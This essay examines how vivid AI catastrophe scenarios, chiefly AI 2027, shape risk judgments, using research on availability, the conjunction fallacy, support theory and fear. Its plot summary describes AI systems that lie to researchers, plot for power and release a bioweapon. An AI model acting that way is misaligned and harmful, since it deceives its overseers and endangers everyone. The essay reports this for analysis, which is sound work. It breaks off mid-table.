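# Emotional Responses to Vivid AI Risk Scenarios and Their Effects on Judgment

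## What are vivid AI risk scenarios, and what would count as good judgment about them?

A vivid AI risk scenario is a detailed story of how AI could cause a catastrophe, rather than an abstract argument or a bare probability. The best-known example is *AI 2027*, which Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland, Thomas Larsen and colleagues published online in April 2025. Kokotajlo left his job as a researcher at OpenAI because he thought the company was acting recklessly, according to The Star's *This AI forecast predicts storms ahead* (2025). The blogger Scott Alexander rewrote the group's material to make it more engaging, and the result reads like a thriller with graphs and footnotes.

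*AI 2027* follows OpenBrain, a fictional American AI company. In 2027 the company automates coding and then most of its own research, so each AI system helps build a stronger successor. China steals one of the models, which tightens the race between the two countries. Meanwhile, OpenBrain's systems have become misaligned, meaning they have acquired goals their makers never intended, and they start plotting to gain power. Researchers catch the AI lying about work that could expose it. The news leaks, and the company must choose between continuing and going back to a weaker model. If it continues, the US government deploys the AI throughout the military and the administration, robot factories multiply, and once enough robots exist, the AI releases a bioweapon that kills everyone. If it slows down, outside researchers join the project and switch to a design whose reasoning humans can read. OpenBrain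 then builds a superintelligence (an AI far better than the best human at every mental task) that serves a small committee of executives and officials, who happen to use their power fairly well.

AI 2027 has two endings. Its writers wrote the extinction ending first, then added the other because they also wanted to show a more hopeful outcome. Rodriguez and Cox, introducing the group's 2026 sequel, describe even that ending as an irreversible concentration of power. The writers gave "predictive accuracy" as their goal but called the story one of many possible futures. In November 2025 they added a note that 2027 had been their single most likely year for human-level AI, and that their median dates were somewhat later.

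Retellings tended to drop these qualifications. Kanchwala (2025), in *Will AI Destroy Humanity In The Next Ten Years?*, offered readers footage of "exactly how it will happen". Critics have oversimplified the story too. El Louadi (2025), in *Humanity in the Age of AI*, reads it as claiming that superintelligent AI "will almost certainly destroy or render humanity obsolete" within a decade, a much stronger claim than the original.

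Almost a million people visited the *AI 2027* site in the first few weeks, according to *AI 2027: Media, Reactions, Criticism* by the AI Futures Project, the nonprofit behind the scenario. Axios' *First look* (2026) lists US Vice President JD Vance among the scenario's readers, and BBC World Service's *AI2027* (2025) recreated scenes from it with AI video tools. The biggest audience came through a video by 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice. Its makers had expected 15,000 to 50,000 views. Their *Retrospective and learnings from AI in Context* reports 8.9 million by December 2025, and *New Video* (Messinger and Floyd, 2026) reports that it had passed 10 million by March. The average viewer watched 29% of the video, so many probably never reached the ending.

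Other warnings combine story and argument to different degrees. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares put a fictional scenario at the centre of their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), but they use it to illustrate a general claim. Soares told the podcast Clearer Thinking that, with anything like present methods, building superhuman AI soon "would be a death sentence". Public statements by insiders usually have no plot. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* quotes Jacob Coxon of the AI company Anthropic, who wrote that "No other human activity poses this level of danger". The sentence was forceful because of who wrote it. Films have plot and imagery and are not presented as forecasts, yet politicians borrow from them. *Congress Asks Better Questions* recounts that Representative Raja Krishnamoorthi opened with a clip from *The Matrix* at a House hearing in June 2025. The association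 with film can also undermine warnings, since some people dismiss the whole idea as science fiction, as National Geographic notes.

Vivid accounts of AI risk differ in their value as evidence. An insider's statement is some evidence of what a well-placed person believes, while a film provides almost no evidence. *AI 2027* combines causal claims, numbers and frightening images, so it is hard to tell afterwards which of them affected a reader.

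### Four things a story can change

A story of this kind can change how probable readers think the catastrophe is, how worried they feel, what they do, and how accurate their probability estimates are. These effects can easily occur separately, though people often treat them as one.

People often use p(doom) as shorthand for their estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction or a comparable permanent catastrophe. Axios collected some of these estimates. The AI safety scientist Roman Yampolskiy has said 99.99%, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei 10–25%, and Elon Musk around 20%. Yann LeCun, a prominent AI researcher, considers doom much less likely than a nuclear holocaust. The estimates vary partly because people define doom differently. Some mean literal extinction, and others include the collapse of civilisation or a loss of human control. Under a broad enough definition,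 even the "hopeful" ending of *AI 2027* might count as doom. Geoffrey Hinton, whose own range is 10–20%, told CNN that anyone who gives such numbers "is really just making a wild guess".

Concern is how worried people say they are, and it can change even when the evidence doesn't. Messinger and Floyd's *80,000 Hours is producing AI in Context* announced the video channel. One commenter there had already read *AI 2027* and felt more emotion when watching the adaptation. The commenter already knew the story, so the images and music added hardly any new information about the future of AI.

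Worry does not always lead to action. Another commenter on *80,000 Hours is producing AI in Context* described feeling dread and thinking "oh gosh, there's nothing I can do". The video's makers admit that they lack good data on whether it changes anyone's behaviour. Someone can also favour action while thinking the story wildly improbable. In *The “AI 2027” Scenario*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus calls the chance of its darkest ending within a decade "indistinguishable from zero", but he still wants the United States to legislate on AI risks.

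Vance is the most consequential case, but an ambiguous one. Soon after reading the scenario, he told Ross Douthat of the *New York Times* that he did not know whether the US government could pause if AI seemed to be getting out of control, because China might not pause too. In a thread on the forum LessWrong, *SE Gyges' response to AI 2027*, Gyges takes this as proof that the scenario failed, because a reader in the White House came away thinking about the race. Another commenter replies that competition with China was Washington's usual way of seeing things long before, and that getting a vice president to treat a pause as even conceivable is a remarkable result for one piece of writing. We can't tell from the interview who is right, because nobody asked Vance the same question before he read the scenario.

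None of this shows whether anyone's judgment improved. A rise in concern is not in itself an error. Someone who learns that their house stands on a flood plain will worry more and also be better informed. Worry should also depend on the stakes as well as the odds. It is reasonable to worry more about a 1% chance of dying in surgery than about a 1% chance of a scratched car. If a reader had never thought about the possibility of an AI catastrophe, their earlier calm was not a considered judgment, and there is no reason to use it as the benchmark. The reader may have been too calm before, or may have been about right and is now too frightened. A questionnaire that records only the change in worry can't distinguish between these cases.

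### Scoring a probability

Accuracy needs a different yardstick. Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and how often things happen: of the events to which someone gives 20%, about one in five should occur. A single forecast can't show this, so researchers collect many and score them. The most common measure is the Brier score, after the meteorologist Glenn Brier, who proposed it in 1950. It takes the distance between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, and squares it:

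Brier score = (forecast − outcome)², averaged over all the forecasts

Lower Brier scores are better. If an event does not occur, a person who gave it a 20% chance scores 0.2² = 0.04, and a person who gave it 60% scores 0.6² = 0.36. If it does occur, the first scores 0.64 and the second 0.16. Over ten such events, of which two occur, a person who says 20% every time averages 0.16, and a person who says 60% every time averages 0.32.

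The gap follows a simple rule. If events of some kind occur with frequency *p*, and someone always forecasts *f*, the expected score is

*p*(1 − *p*) + (*f* − *p*)²

The first term reflects uncertainty about which of the events will happen, and it applies to anyone who gives them all the same number. The second measures miscalibration and is zero only when the forecast equals the true frequency. Exaggerating in either direction worsens the score on average, so people can expect their best score when they state what they actually believe.

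The same formula separates persuasion from accuracy. A story that moves a reader from 20% to 60% has persuaded them, but it has brought them closer to the truth only if the true figure is above 40%, the midpoint between the two estimates. For a reader who moves from 1% to 10%, the midpoint is 5.5%. So one story could improve the judgment of someone who started near zero and worsen that of someone who started at 20%, even if it shook both equally. An experiment that measures opinions before and after reading shows how far they moved, but judging whether they improved requires independent evidence about the true figure.

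### Why nobody can score extinction

Forecasts of human extinction can't be usefully scored against outcomes. Nobody would be left to score them if extinction happened, and if it didn't, the lowest forecast would always score best. Under a squared-error rule, a 60% forecast would then receive a penalty of 0.36 and a 20% forecast a penalty of 0.04, whether the higher figure was reckless or humanity got lucky. There is also no set of comparable cases from which to estimate a frequency. Squared penalties also barely distinguish between small probabilities. If extinction doesn't happen, a 1% forecast receives a penalty of 0.0001 and a 0.01% forecast receives practically none, although a hundredfold difference in the chance that everyone dies ought to matter a great deal to policy.

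That leaves two indirect tests. One is to score people's predictions of nearer events that bear on the larger question. *AI 2027* can be tested this way because it is specific. In its scenario, the stock market rises 30% in 2026, 10,000 people protest against AI in Washington late that year, and an AI outperforms the best human coders by March 2027. In February 2026 the AI Futures Project published its own grading of the scenario's predictions for 2025. Most of the predictions are single guesses without probabilities, so a Brier score does not apply directly, but one can still measure how far off they were.

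A good record on near events may not carry over to later ones. AI 2027 describes its forecast through the end of 2026 as much better grounded than what follows, because up to that point it mostly extends existing trends. The AI takeover it depicts comes after that. A forecaster could be right about chips, revenues and benchmark scores and wrong about whether an advanced AI would want to harm anyone. Accurate early predictions should raise one's trust in the later ones somewhat, but it's hard to say by how much.

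The other test is whether the reasoning is coherent, which anyone can check today. The chance of extinction by 2030 cannot exceed the chance of extinction by 2040. Likewise, the chance that AI kills everyone in the particular way *AI 2027* depicts cannot exceed the chance that AI kills everyone in any way. If a reader puts the *AI 2027* version at 15% and extinction from AI overall at 10%, at least one of the numbers is wrong. One can also ask what moved an estimate. A reader who says "I hadn't realised that an AI might have reasons to behave well during testing" gives a reason that others can examine, while a reader who can only say that the ending was horrifying does not.

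Coherence is a weak test, though, because it can reveal some mistakes but not the right probability. Someone who consistently puts p(doom) at 99% passes, as does someone who consistently puts it at one in a million.

### Two rival expectations

People who have thought about these stories disagree over which way they push judgment, and both sides have a reasonable case.

On the first view, vivid scenarios correct a failure of imagination. No one has lived through a machine takeover, so people have no remembered cases to draw on, and they can easily follow an abstract argument, find no fault in it and carry on as before. Their low estimate of the risk may reflect little more than never having pictured how a takeover could happen. A story has to fill in the steps, such as who would hand over control and why nobody would switch the system off. *AI 2027* argues that painting the whole picture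 brings up overlooked questions, or shows that a possibility is more or less likely than it had seemed. Yoshua Bengio, one of the most prominent AI researchers, recommended the scenario on similar grounds while warning that "Nobody has a crystal ball". Even Marcus grants that too many people are behaving passively and that it is good to shake them up.

On the second view, the detail itself misleads. A writer has to pick one path, and the reader spends time imagining that path but not the others, including the many on which nothing terrible happens. The chosen path then seems more likely than it is. Marcus thinks *AI 2027* persuades through narrative technique rather than forecasting. Eli Lifland, who co-wrote it, acknowledges a trade-off in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026): vague statements are more likely to be true, but specific ones are useful for working through how events might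 unfold, even when any particular one is unlikely.

The two views lead to different predictions. If stories mainly get people to think about a question they had neglected, they should move those who had hardly considered it and have little effect on those who already knew the arguments. If stories persuade by being vivid, an equally gripping story about a future that goes well should lower the same reader's estimate by a similar amount, with no more evidence behind it. Both views can be true of the same reader. Someone might go from near zero to 5% on the general danger, which could well be an improvement, and also become convinced that it will come through a stolen model, a race with China and a bioweapon.

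## Why can a detailed story seem likelier than a bare claim?

Psychologists have studied this question since the early 1970s, mostly using elections, diseases and floods as examples. They have found some evidence that people tend to underrate dangers they can't picture, as defenders of vivid scenarios suspect, and to overrate a particular course of events once somebody has described it to them step by step, as critics suspect.

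### Imagining an event

The availability heuristic means judging how likely something is by how easily examples or images of it come to mind. Tversky and Kahneman (1973), in *Availability*, described this habit and tested it in ten studies. In one, 152 people judged whether each of five consonants (K, L, N, R and V) appears more often as the first or third letter of English words. All five appear more often as the third letter. But words that begin with K come to mind much faster than words with K as the third letter, and 105 people judged most of the five consonants to be more common as the first letter. In a variant of the study, paying people for accuracy made no difference.

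Judging how likely something is by how easily examples come to mind is sensible most of the time, because common things are usually easier to recall than rare ones. It misleads when something other than frequency makes an example easy to recall.

Tversky and Kahneman suggested that when an event has no relevant past cases, people try to build a story that leads from the present to the event. If no reasonable story comes to mind, they treat the event as close to impossible. If a compelling one does, they treat the event as likely and then find it harder to think of stories that end differently. Tversky and Kahneman supposed that many readers had felt accidental nuclear war become more probable after watching a film that portrayed one, though they based this on common experience rather than an experiment.

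The same mechanism can produce complacency. Tversky and Kahneman cite the geographer Robert Kates, who found that people managing flood plains treated the floods they had recently experienced as the worst they needed to worry about. Nobody has experienced an AI takeover, so on this account, people who have never heard a story about one will think it unlikely, however good the abstract arguments are. Once a story circulates widely, repetition can make it come to mind even more easily, in what scholars call an availability cascade.

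Carroll (1978), in *The Effect of Imagining an Event on Expectations for the Event*, tested whether imagining an outcome makes it seem more likely. Before the 1976 American presidential election, some of 97 undergraduates imagined Jimmy Carter winning and others imagined Gerald Ford winning. Those who imagined a Carter victory gave Carter better chances than those who imagined a Ford victory, although they had learned nothing new about either candidate. In a second experiment, 93 undergraduates imagined a good or a bad season for a college football team that had won the previous championship. Those who imagined a good season were more likely to predict an invitation to a major bowl game, but the two groups did not differ in the season record they predicted. Some students in both experiments also had to explain the outcome they had imagined, but this did not strengthen the effect.

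Gregory, Cialdini and Carpenter reported in 1982 that people who imagined winning a contest or being arrested for a crime came to believe more strongly that it could happen to them. They also gave some homeowners information about cable television and asked others to imagine watching and enjoying it. About 47% of those who imagined it later subscribed, compared with about 20% of those who only received the information. This large difference isn't direct evidence of a change in probability judgments, because imagining cable television may simply have made people want it.

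In *Imagining Can Heighten or Lower the Perceived Likelihood of Contracting a Disease* (1985, republished 2012), Sherman, Cialdini and colleagues told students about an invented disease. Some students read about familiar symptoms, such as headaches and low energy, and others about symptoms that are hard to picture, such as an inflamed liver. Students who imagined having the familiar symptoms thought themselves likelier to catch the disease than students who had only read the description. When the symptoms were hard to picture, trying to imagine the disease made it seem less likely.

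Someone who hears that a misaligned superintelligence might kill everyone will probably try to picture it, and most people know few details they could use. If the disease result carries over, the attempt could leave them less convinced than before. A month-by-month scenario gives them the details they would otherwise have to imagine. The parallel is only suggestive, because an invented disease is very different from human extinction, but it does mean that a bare claim is not a neutral baseline, since an abstract warning may bias people towards calm.

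Availability is one possible explanation for these results. Koehler (1991), in *Explanation, Imagination, and Confidence in Judgment*, reviewed the experiments and proposed another, that people who imagine or explain something temporarily assume it is true and then check how well it fits what they know. Meanwhile, they look for different evidence, read it more favourably and overlook alternatives, and some of the extra confidence remains afterwards. On Koehler's account, any task that makes people treat a hypothesis as true will increase their confidence in it. Reading a long scenario from start to finish seems to be such a task. Tešić and Hahn still describe the basic finding as consistent, and note that people believe some explanations more readily because they are simple.

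Explaining an outcome can make it seem likelier even when people know it is hypothetical. *Multiple Explanation* (Hirt and Markman, 1995) describes a 1977 experiment in which participants read psychiatric patients' case histories and wrote explanations of why a patient might later have committed suicide or contributed to the Peace Corps. They knew the event was invented but still came to think it more likely. In another experiment, people who had explained an invented social theory were still more confident in it a week later.

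Hirt and Markman tested a way to undo this in three experiments. They had some participants explain a second outcome as well as the first, and these participants made less biased judgments. The second outcome had to be plausible, but it did not have to be the opposite of the first, because explaining it seemed to prompt people to think of other possibilities on their own.

The two endings of *AI 2027* probably only partly offset the persuasive effect of its detail, because they share everything up to the company's decision. A reader who finishes both has considered two ways the crisis might end, but not how it might never begin. A story in which AI research slows down in 2026, or engineers find and fix the misalignment early, would offset the effect better if the reader found it believable.

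### Absorption and vividness

Green and Brock (2000), in *The Role of Transportation in the Persuasiveness of Public Narratives*, used the word "transportation" for absorption in a story, with attention, imagery and feeling all engaged. One of their stories describes an attack by a psychiatric patient in a shopping mall. According to OnFiction (2014), a blog about the psychology of fiction, they measured absorption by asking readers to rate eleven general statements, such as "I was mentally involved in the narrative while reading it", and four about images from the particular story.

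In the first experiment, with 97 participants, the more absorbed readers held more beliefs that agreed with the story and thought better of its protagonists. In the second, with 69, the more absorbed readers noticed fewer false notes in the text. Green and Brock also found that labelling a story as fact or fiction generally made no difference. This is discouraging for anyone who relies on disclaimers. *AI 2027* describes its story as one of many possible futures, but an absorbed reader could accept this and still come away with beliefs shaped by the one they had read about.

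An alternative explanation is that people may get absorbed in stories that match what they already think. In *Transportation Into Narrative Worlds*, Green (2004) gave 152 undergraduates a story about a gay man who attends his college fraternity's reunion. The readers who were more absorbed found the story more realistic, and those with relevant knowledge or experience tended to be more absorbed. Some of the agreement between absorbed readers and their stories may therefore have existed beforehand. This probably doesn't explain all of it, because Green and Brock also used reading instructions to reduce absorption in one of their experiments, and readers' beliefs then agreed less with the story. In a later review, Green and Appel (2024) list reduced resistance to persuasion among the likely processes and say that narratives change people "at least temporarily".

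Psychologists expected vivid information to persuade better than dull information, but had surprising difficulty showing that it does. In 1982 Shelley Taylor and Suzanne Thompson reviewed the laboratory evidence and called the effect "weak if existent at all". Kisielius and Sternthal (1986), in *Examining the Vividness Controversy*, reported that vividness often had no effect on attitudes, sometimes improved them and sometimes made them worse. They suggested that vivid material makes people think more about a subject, and that its effect depends on whether those thoughts are favourable, so a lurid passage about killer robots might remind one reader of reasons to worry and another of a bad film.

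*Revealing the elusive effects of vividness* (Blondé and Girandola, 2016) pooled 43 experiments with 7,575 participants. The experiments compared plainer messages with vivid ones, which used features such as pictures, personal testimony or concrete wording. Vividness shifted attitudes by 0.31 standard deviations and intentions by 0.39. An effect of 0.31 means that the average person who saw the vivid message scored higher than about 62% of those who saw the plain one, compared with 50% if vividness had no effect. Removing outliers reduced the estimates to 0.17 and 0.22.

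Even those figures may be somewhat high. The two psychologists left out experiments that reported a non-significant result without giving the averages, which tends to remove small effects. Their formal test for publication bias did not reach significance, but their plots of the results were lopsided in the way such bias would produce. The figures may also not apply to AI scenarios, because many of the experiments concerned advertising, most of the participants were students, and the effect on attitudes was weaker for negative topics than for positive ones. Most importantly, the experiments measured attitudes and intentions rather than judgments of probability.

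In one study that Blondé and Girandola discuss, people rated a vivid message as more persuasive than a plain one, although it changed their own attitudes no more than the plain one did. This is a reason for caution about judging a scenario's influence by how gripping it is. Critics and admirers who find *AI 2027* masterfully written may both overestimate its effect on other people.

The imagination experiments produced more consistent results than the vividness experiments, probably because participants who imagined or explained an outcome had to work out how it could come about. Adding a photograph to a health leaflet makes a claim more vivid without requiring that work. A scenario such as *AI 2027* has plenty of vivid detail, but its chain of causes may have the stronger effect.

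### The arithmetic of added detail

A chain of causes has a price, which follows from the most basic rule of probability. The chance that two things both happen can't be greater than the chance that one of them happens:

P(A and B) ≤ P(A)

A and B together can't be more likely than A, because every future that contains both also contains A. Suppose a story has six steps, and each has an 80% chance of happening if the earlier ones have happened. The chance of the whole story is 0.8 to the sixth power, or about 26%. If the writer adds a seventh step with a 90% chance, such as a scene that explains why the government failed to intervene, the chance of the whole story falls to about 24%. Many readers will still find the longer version more convincing, because it answers a question that had bothered them.

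The conjunction fallacy is rating a combination of events as more probable than one of those events alone. In *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, Tversky and Kahneman (1983) showed that detailed forecasts readily produce it. In April 1982, they asked 245 undergraduates at the University of British Columbia to estimate the chance of a disaster in the following year. Half were asked about a flood somewhere in North America that would drown more than 1,000 people, and the other half about an earthquake in California that would cause such a flood. The average estimate was 2.2% for the flood and 3.1% for the earthquake and flood together, although an earthquake in California is only one of many possible causes of such a flood.

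Experts did the same when Tversky and Kahneman questioned 115 participants, most of them professional analysts, at a forecasting congress in Istanbul that July. One group put the chance of a complete break in diplomatic relations between the United States and the Soviet Union in 1983 at 0.14% on average. A different group put the chance of a Russian invasion of Poland followed by such a break at 0.47%, more than three times as high. The average was 0.22% for a 30% drop in American oil consumption and 0.36% for the same drop together with a dramatic rise in oil prices. Tversky and Kahneman thought this gap was smaller because anyone who considers a big drop in consumption thinks of high prices anyway.

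Adding a plausible motive can also make a claim seem likelier. Students read about Mr P., a secretive importer with a conviction for smuggling, and ranked the likelihood of several possible findings from a police investigation. One was that he had killed an employee. For half of the students, the statement added that he did it to stop the employee talking to the police. Among students given this motive, 50% ranked the killing above the possibility that Mr P. was a drug addict, compared with 23% of the others. The psychologists found that a motive has this effect when it is reasonable and fairly likely but not obvious. Much of the detail in an AI takeover story supplies such a motive, since most people see no reason why a computer program would want to harm anyone.

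Some psychologists doubt that these answers are errors. In the most famous problem, people read about Linda, an outspoken philosophy graduate who cares about social justice, and most rank "bank teller and active in the feminist movement" as more probable than "bank teller". They may take "bank teller" to mean one who is not a feminist, or "probable" to mean something like "believable". Tversky and Kahneman answered with a bet that did not mention probability. People chose one of three sequences of coloured die rolls and would win $25 if theirs came up. One sequence was a shorter one on the list with an extra roll at the front, so it could win only if the shorter one did too. But it had a more typical mix of colours, and 65% of the people who played for real money chose it. Misreading can't explain that choice, though it can explain some answers to the Linda problem. The forecasting results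 are also hard to explain as misreading, because each participant saw only one version. Yudkowsky points out in *Conjunction Fallacy* that the people asked about a diplomatic break saw no mention of an invasion that they might have taken the question to exclude.

Because separate groups gave the two estimates, no individual forecaster contradicted themselves. The two averages are inconsistent, but we cannot tell from that which one is wrong. The 0.47% may have been too high because the invasion made a good story. Or the 0.14% may have been too low because the people who gave it had not thought of an invasion of Poland and would have raised their figure if someone had mentioned it. Tversky and Kahneman allow for both kinds of mistake. If the second kind is common, a scenario can improve an estimate by reminding people of a cause they had overlooked. Even then, someone who has read the scenario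 cannot justify giving it a higher probability than the outcome it leads to.

That mistake is fairly easy to prevent by asking people to count cases instead of estimating percentages. When Tversky and Kahneman asked what percentage of men in a health survey had had a heart attack, and what percentage were both over 55 and had had one, 65% of respondents gave the higher figure to the combination. When they asked how many men out of 100, the share fell to 25%. It fell to 11% when people also had to estimate how many of the 100 were over 55. A reader of *AI 2027* could similarly estimate how many of 1,000 ways the next decade might go include an AI takeover, and how many of those also include a stolen model and a bioweapon.

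### Many routes to one outcome

So far detail has looked like a source of overestimates. But people also underestimate outcomes that can come about in many different ways, because no single way seems likely. In 1994 Tversky and Derek Koehler, the author of the 1991 review, proposed a theory that covers both errors. They called it support theory, and its central idea is that people attach probabilities to descriptions of events, and not to the events themselves. A description brings some amount of evidence to mind, which the theory calls its support, *s*. The judged probability of A rather than B is A's share of the total:

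*P*(A rather than B) = *s*(A) / (*s*(A) + *s*(B))

Unpacking an event means listing the ways it could happen. This usually increases the event's support, because the list reminds people of possibilities that the general label did not bring to mind. In one of Tversky and Koehler's studies, students estimated on average that 58% of deaths were due to "natural causes". When students estimated the shares for heart disease, cancer and other natural causes separately, their answers added up to 73%. The true figure was above 90%, so in this case unpacking made the estimates more accurate.

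Unpacking a category into its parts tends to raise estimates even when they are already too high, so it can just as easily make them less accurate. A student who attributes 58% of deaths to natural causes leaves 42% for accidents, murders and suicides, which actually account for less than a tenth. Listing those causes separately will tend to push the student's 42% even higher.

Suppose a reader starts with 10 units of support for an AI catastrophe and 90 for everything else, and so judges the risk at 10%. An article then describes three routes to catastrophe, and the reader gives each one 8 units. The catastrophe now has 24 units against 90, and the judged risk rises to 21%. If another writer describes how progress might stall or how safety research might succeed, support for the good outcomes might double to 180. The judged risk would then be 24 out of 204, or about 12%. The reader hasn't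 learned how likely any of the routes is, and most of the rise to 21% came from seeing only one side described in detail.

However, the probabilities of separate routes to a catastrophe add up. If ten mutually exclusive routes each have a 3% chance, the total is 30%. All ten stories will probably turn out to be false, but someone who dismisses them one at a time as far-fetched will badly underestimate the danger.

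The disagreement over whether a catastrophe is more like a chain of steps or a set of alternative routes therefore matters, because the same bias could make people overestimate or underestimate the risk. Tversky and Kahneman note that judging by scenarios favours the success of a careful plan, which runs through a sequence of likely steps, over its failure, which can happen in many unlikely ways. The dark ending of *AI 2027* describes an AI carrying out a successful plan, so readers will tend to overrate its likelihood if the AI has to get every step right. But human efforts to keep control of such systems are also a plan, and if that plan depends on every step going right, people will tend to overrate its chances too.

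### The objections to *AI 2027*

Marcus had the conjunction problem in mind when he called the scenario's ending all but impossible. He compares the scenario's appeal to the Linda problem and calls the whole "a house of improbable longshots". As an illustration, he supposes that the story needs eight independent events, each with a 5% chance, which he considers generous. The chance of all eight happening is then about one in 26 billion.

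The direction of the argument is right, but Marcus's figure is of little use because it treats the steps as independent. They largely depend on how fast AI improves, and if it improves very fast, several of them become likely together. If eight events with a 5% chance each always occurred together, the chance of all eight would be 5%, more than a billion times Marcus's figure. The calculation should use the chance of each step given the earlier ones. At 50% per step, the eight steps give 0.4%, and at 80% they give 17%. Steps that come true also drop out of the calculation, so the chance of the full scenario rises as the early predictions succeed.

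Marcus writes in one place that a late step pushes back the timeline, and in another that the entire scenario falls apart if any single step doesn't happen. But a five-year delay would falsify *AI 2027* as a dated forecast and still leave most of the danger in place. His criticism of the dates is strong. He points out that the scenario's own appendix has three forecasts for when an AI will outperform the best human coders, that all three allow for a much later arrival, and that only one gives even odds of it by 2027. Every later event in the story depends on that step.

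Defenders of the scenario reply that it illustrates a class of futures. They say readers need not believe in the particular theft, committee or bioweapon, which stand in for espionage, concentrated power and lethal technology in general. The writers had to choose some version to show how the parts fit together. Tversky and Kahneman would accept much of this. They say that scenarios can stimulate the imagination, show that an outcome is feasible and set bounds on its probability. A detailed story sets a lower bound because someone who seriously gives *AI 2027* a 1% chance has to give AI catastrophe in general at least 1%. Tversky and Kahneman also observe that a specific forecast can be more useful than a vague one although it is less likely to be true, which is close to Lifland's own defence.

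This reply answers the objection that the exact story is very improbable, because any detailed account of the next ten years is very improbable, including a cheerful one. Marcus's calculation is a good reason not to plan for a bloodless coup by 2035, but it gives us little reason to think that the general risk is negligible.

But if the claim is about a class of futures, someone has to estimate the probability of that class, which defenders of this reply don't always do. That probability can't be read off the story. Marcus complains that *AI 2027* contains no estimates of how likely other scenarios are, and his complaint still holds. Ten routes at 3% each add up to 30%, but if each is really 0.3%, the total is only 3%.

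The routes may also share a step. Nearly all takeover stories require an AI that acquires aims of its own and can defeat human attempts to stop it. Marcus thinks machines might never develop such aims, or might not soon. Adding routes is persuasive, as support theory predicts, but if a reader gives the shared step a 5% chance, the combined probability of all the routes that depend on it can't exceed 5%. The useful evidence bears directly on that step, such as experiments on whether AI systems pursue hidden goals, and readers can assess it without reading a story.

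Critics of narrative argument say that a story is no evidence at all, since someone can always write another with the opposite ending. Yudkowsky made a version of this case years before he put a fictional scenario in his own book. In his *Conjunction Fallacy* essay, he asks readers how many details their favourite futurist adds. In a companion piece on "burdensome details", he argues that every added detail needs its own justification, and that people should feel it as a weight on the story, though they tend to feel it as support. In another essay, on generalising from fictional evidence, he objects to treating films such as *The Terminator* as if they were past cases. A screenwriter chooses events for their effect on the audience, so the film gives no information about what real machines would do, but it can still set the starting point for people's thinking.

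*AI 2027* was intended as a prediction and includes graphs and footnotes that others can check, so it is not quite fictional evidence in this sense. The arguments in those notes deserve as much weight as they would in a dull report. The President's troubled thoughts and the domesticated human-like creatures of the ending add no evidence, and a reader who becomes more worried about AI because of them has made the mistake that Yudkowsky describes. Likewise, the scenario in his book with Soares can make their general argument easier to follow but not stronger.

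Marcus's most durable objection is that the writing sometimes hides a missing mechanism. He says the story's more advanced systems arrive through breakthroughs that the text names but hardly explains. At some of these points the narrative turns to politics, so readers learn that the President's advisers think human-level AI is imminent, but not how anyone built it. If Green and Brock are right about false notes, an absorbed reader is less likely to notice the gap. Saying that the story represents a class of futures doesn't answer this objection, because every future in which AI improves this quickly needs some mechanism for the improvement. Readers can check for themselves by reducing each turning point in the plot to a single sentence, without the characters, and asking what they think of it.

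## What does fear do to judgments of risk?

The ease with which people think of something can distort their judgment even when no emotion is involved. For example, people misjudge how often words begin with the letter K. A story in which everyone dies is frightening as well as easy to picture. Psychologists have tried to work out what the fear adds, mostly by studying responses to electric shocks, poisoned water and terrorism.

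### Judging by how something feels

The affect heuristic means judging how risky or beneficial something is by how good or bad it feels. Slovic, Finucane and colleagues (2007) point out in *The affect heuristic* that such feelings arise almost at once, for example in response to the word "treasure". Relying on such a general impression takes much less effort than weighing the pros and cons.

Dangerous activities tend to have large benefits, because societies rarely tolerate things that are both dangerous and useless. Yet the more dangerous people think something is, the less beneficial they tend to think it is. Finucane, Alhakami and colleagues (2000), in *The Affect Heuristic in Judgments of Risks and Benefits*, suspected that both judgments come from one overall feeling. They asked 54 psychology students in Australia to rate the risks and benefits of 23 things, such as cars, pesticides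 and nuclear power plants. About half the students had only 5.2 seconds for each rating, because the researchers expected people in a hurry to rely more on feeling. The average correlation between risk and benefit ratings was −0.45 for the hurried students and −0.33 for the others, where −1 would be a perfect inverse relationship. The difference was only borderline statistically significant.

In a second experiment, they gave people information about either a technology's risks or its benefits, and this changed their judgments of both. People who learned that the benefits were large, for example, thought the risks were smaller. A 2021 replication, *Risky Therefore Not Beneficial*, found the same strong negative relationship between judged risk and judged benefit for three technologies, in two studies with enough participants to detect it reliably.

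The habit is especially misleading for AI because AI's benefits and dangers both grow with its capability. A system that can design a vaccine may also be able to design a pathogen. Someone who enjoys using a chatbot will tend to think the risks are low, and someone frightened by *AI 2027* will tend to think the benefits are low. An article about AI curing a disease could also lower readers' estimates of the likelihood of catastrophe, even though it contains no evidence about catastrophe.

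A gripping story often triggers both the affect heuristic, which depends on how an image feels, and the availability heuristic, which depends on how easily the image comes to mind. *Risk as Feelings* (Loewenstein, Weber and colleagues, 2001) describes an experiment that helps separate the two. People who had read sad newspaper articles gave higher estimates for various causes of death, including floods and disease, than people who had read happy ones. A sad article doesn't obviously make a flood easier to picture, so the mood itself probably raised the estimates.

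Loewenstein and his co-authors also proposed the bolder risk-as-feelings hypothesis. In the affect heuristic, a feeling shapes the judgment. The risk-as-feelings hypothesis adds that people can judge a risk soberly, have a feeling that contradicts the judgment, and act on the feeling. Someone can be afraid of flying while knowing that the plane is very unlikely to crash. Vividness strongly affects such feelings even when it adds no information. In one study, people offered more for flight insurance that covered death from "terrorist acts" than for insurance that covered death from "all possible causes", although the second policy covers everything the first does.

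The commenter already knew the plot of *AI 2027* but felt more emotion when watching the video, which fits this account. A person who puts p(doom) at 2% could be more frightened than someone who puts it at 30%.

### When 1% and 20% feel the same

Probability neglect means focusing on how bad an outcome would be and giving too little weight to how likely it is. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein argued in *Probability Neglect* (2002) that strong emotions make this much worse. The best-known evidence comes from *Money, Kisses, and Electric Shocks* (Rottenstreich and Hsee, 2001). Each participant imagined an experiment with either a 1% or a 99% chance of a bad outcome, and said how much they would pay to avoid taking part. For some the bad outcome was losing $20, and for others it was a short, painful but not dangerous electric shock.

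In a similar experiment, Sunstein asked about 100 law students at the University of Chicago how much they would pay to eliminate a cancer risk from arsenic in their drinking water. The risk was one in a million for some students and one in 100,000 for others. Half the students also read that the cancer was "very gruesome and intensely painful" and that it eats away at the internal organs.

| Outcome | Median payment at the lower probability | Median payment at the higher probability |
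|---|---|---|
| Losing $20 | $1 (1%) | $18 (99%) |
| Electric shock | $7 (1%) | $10 (99%) |
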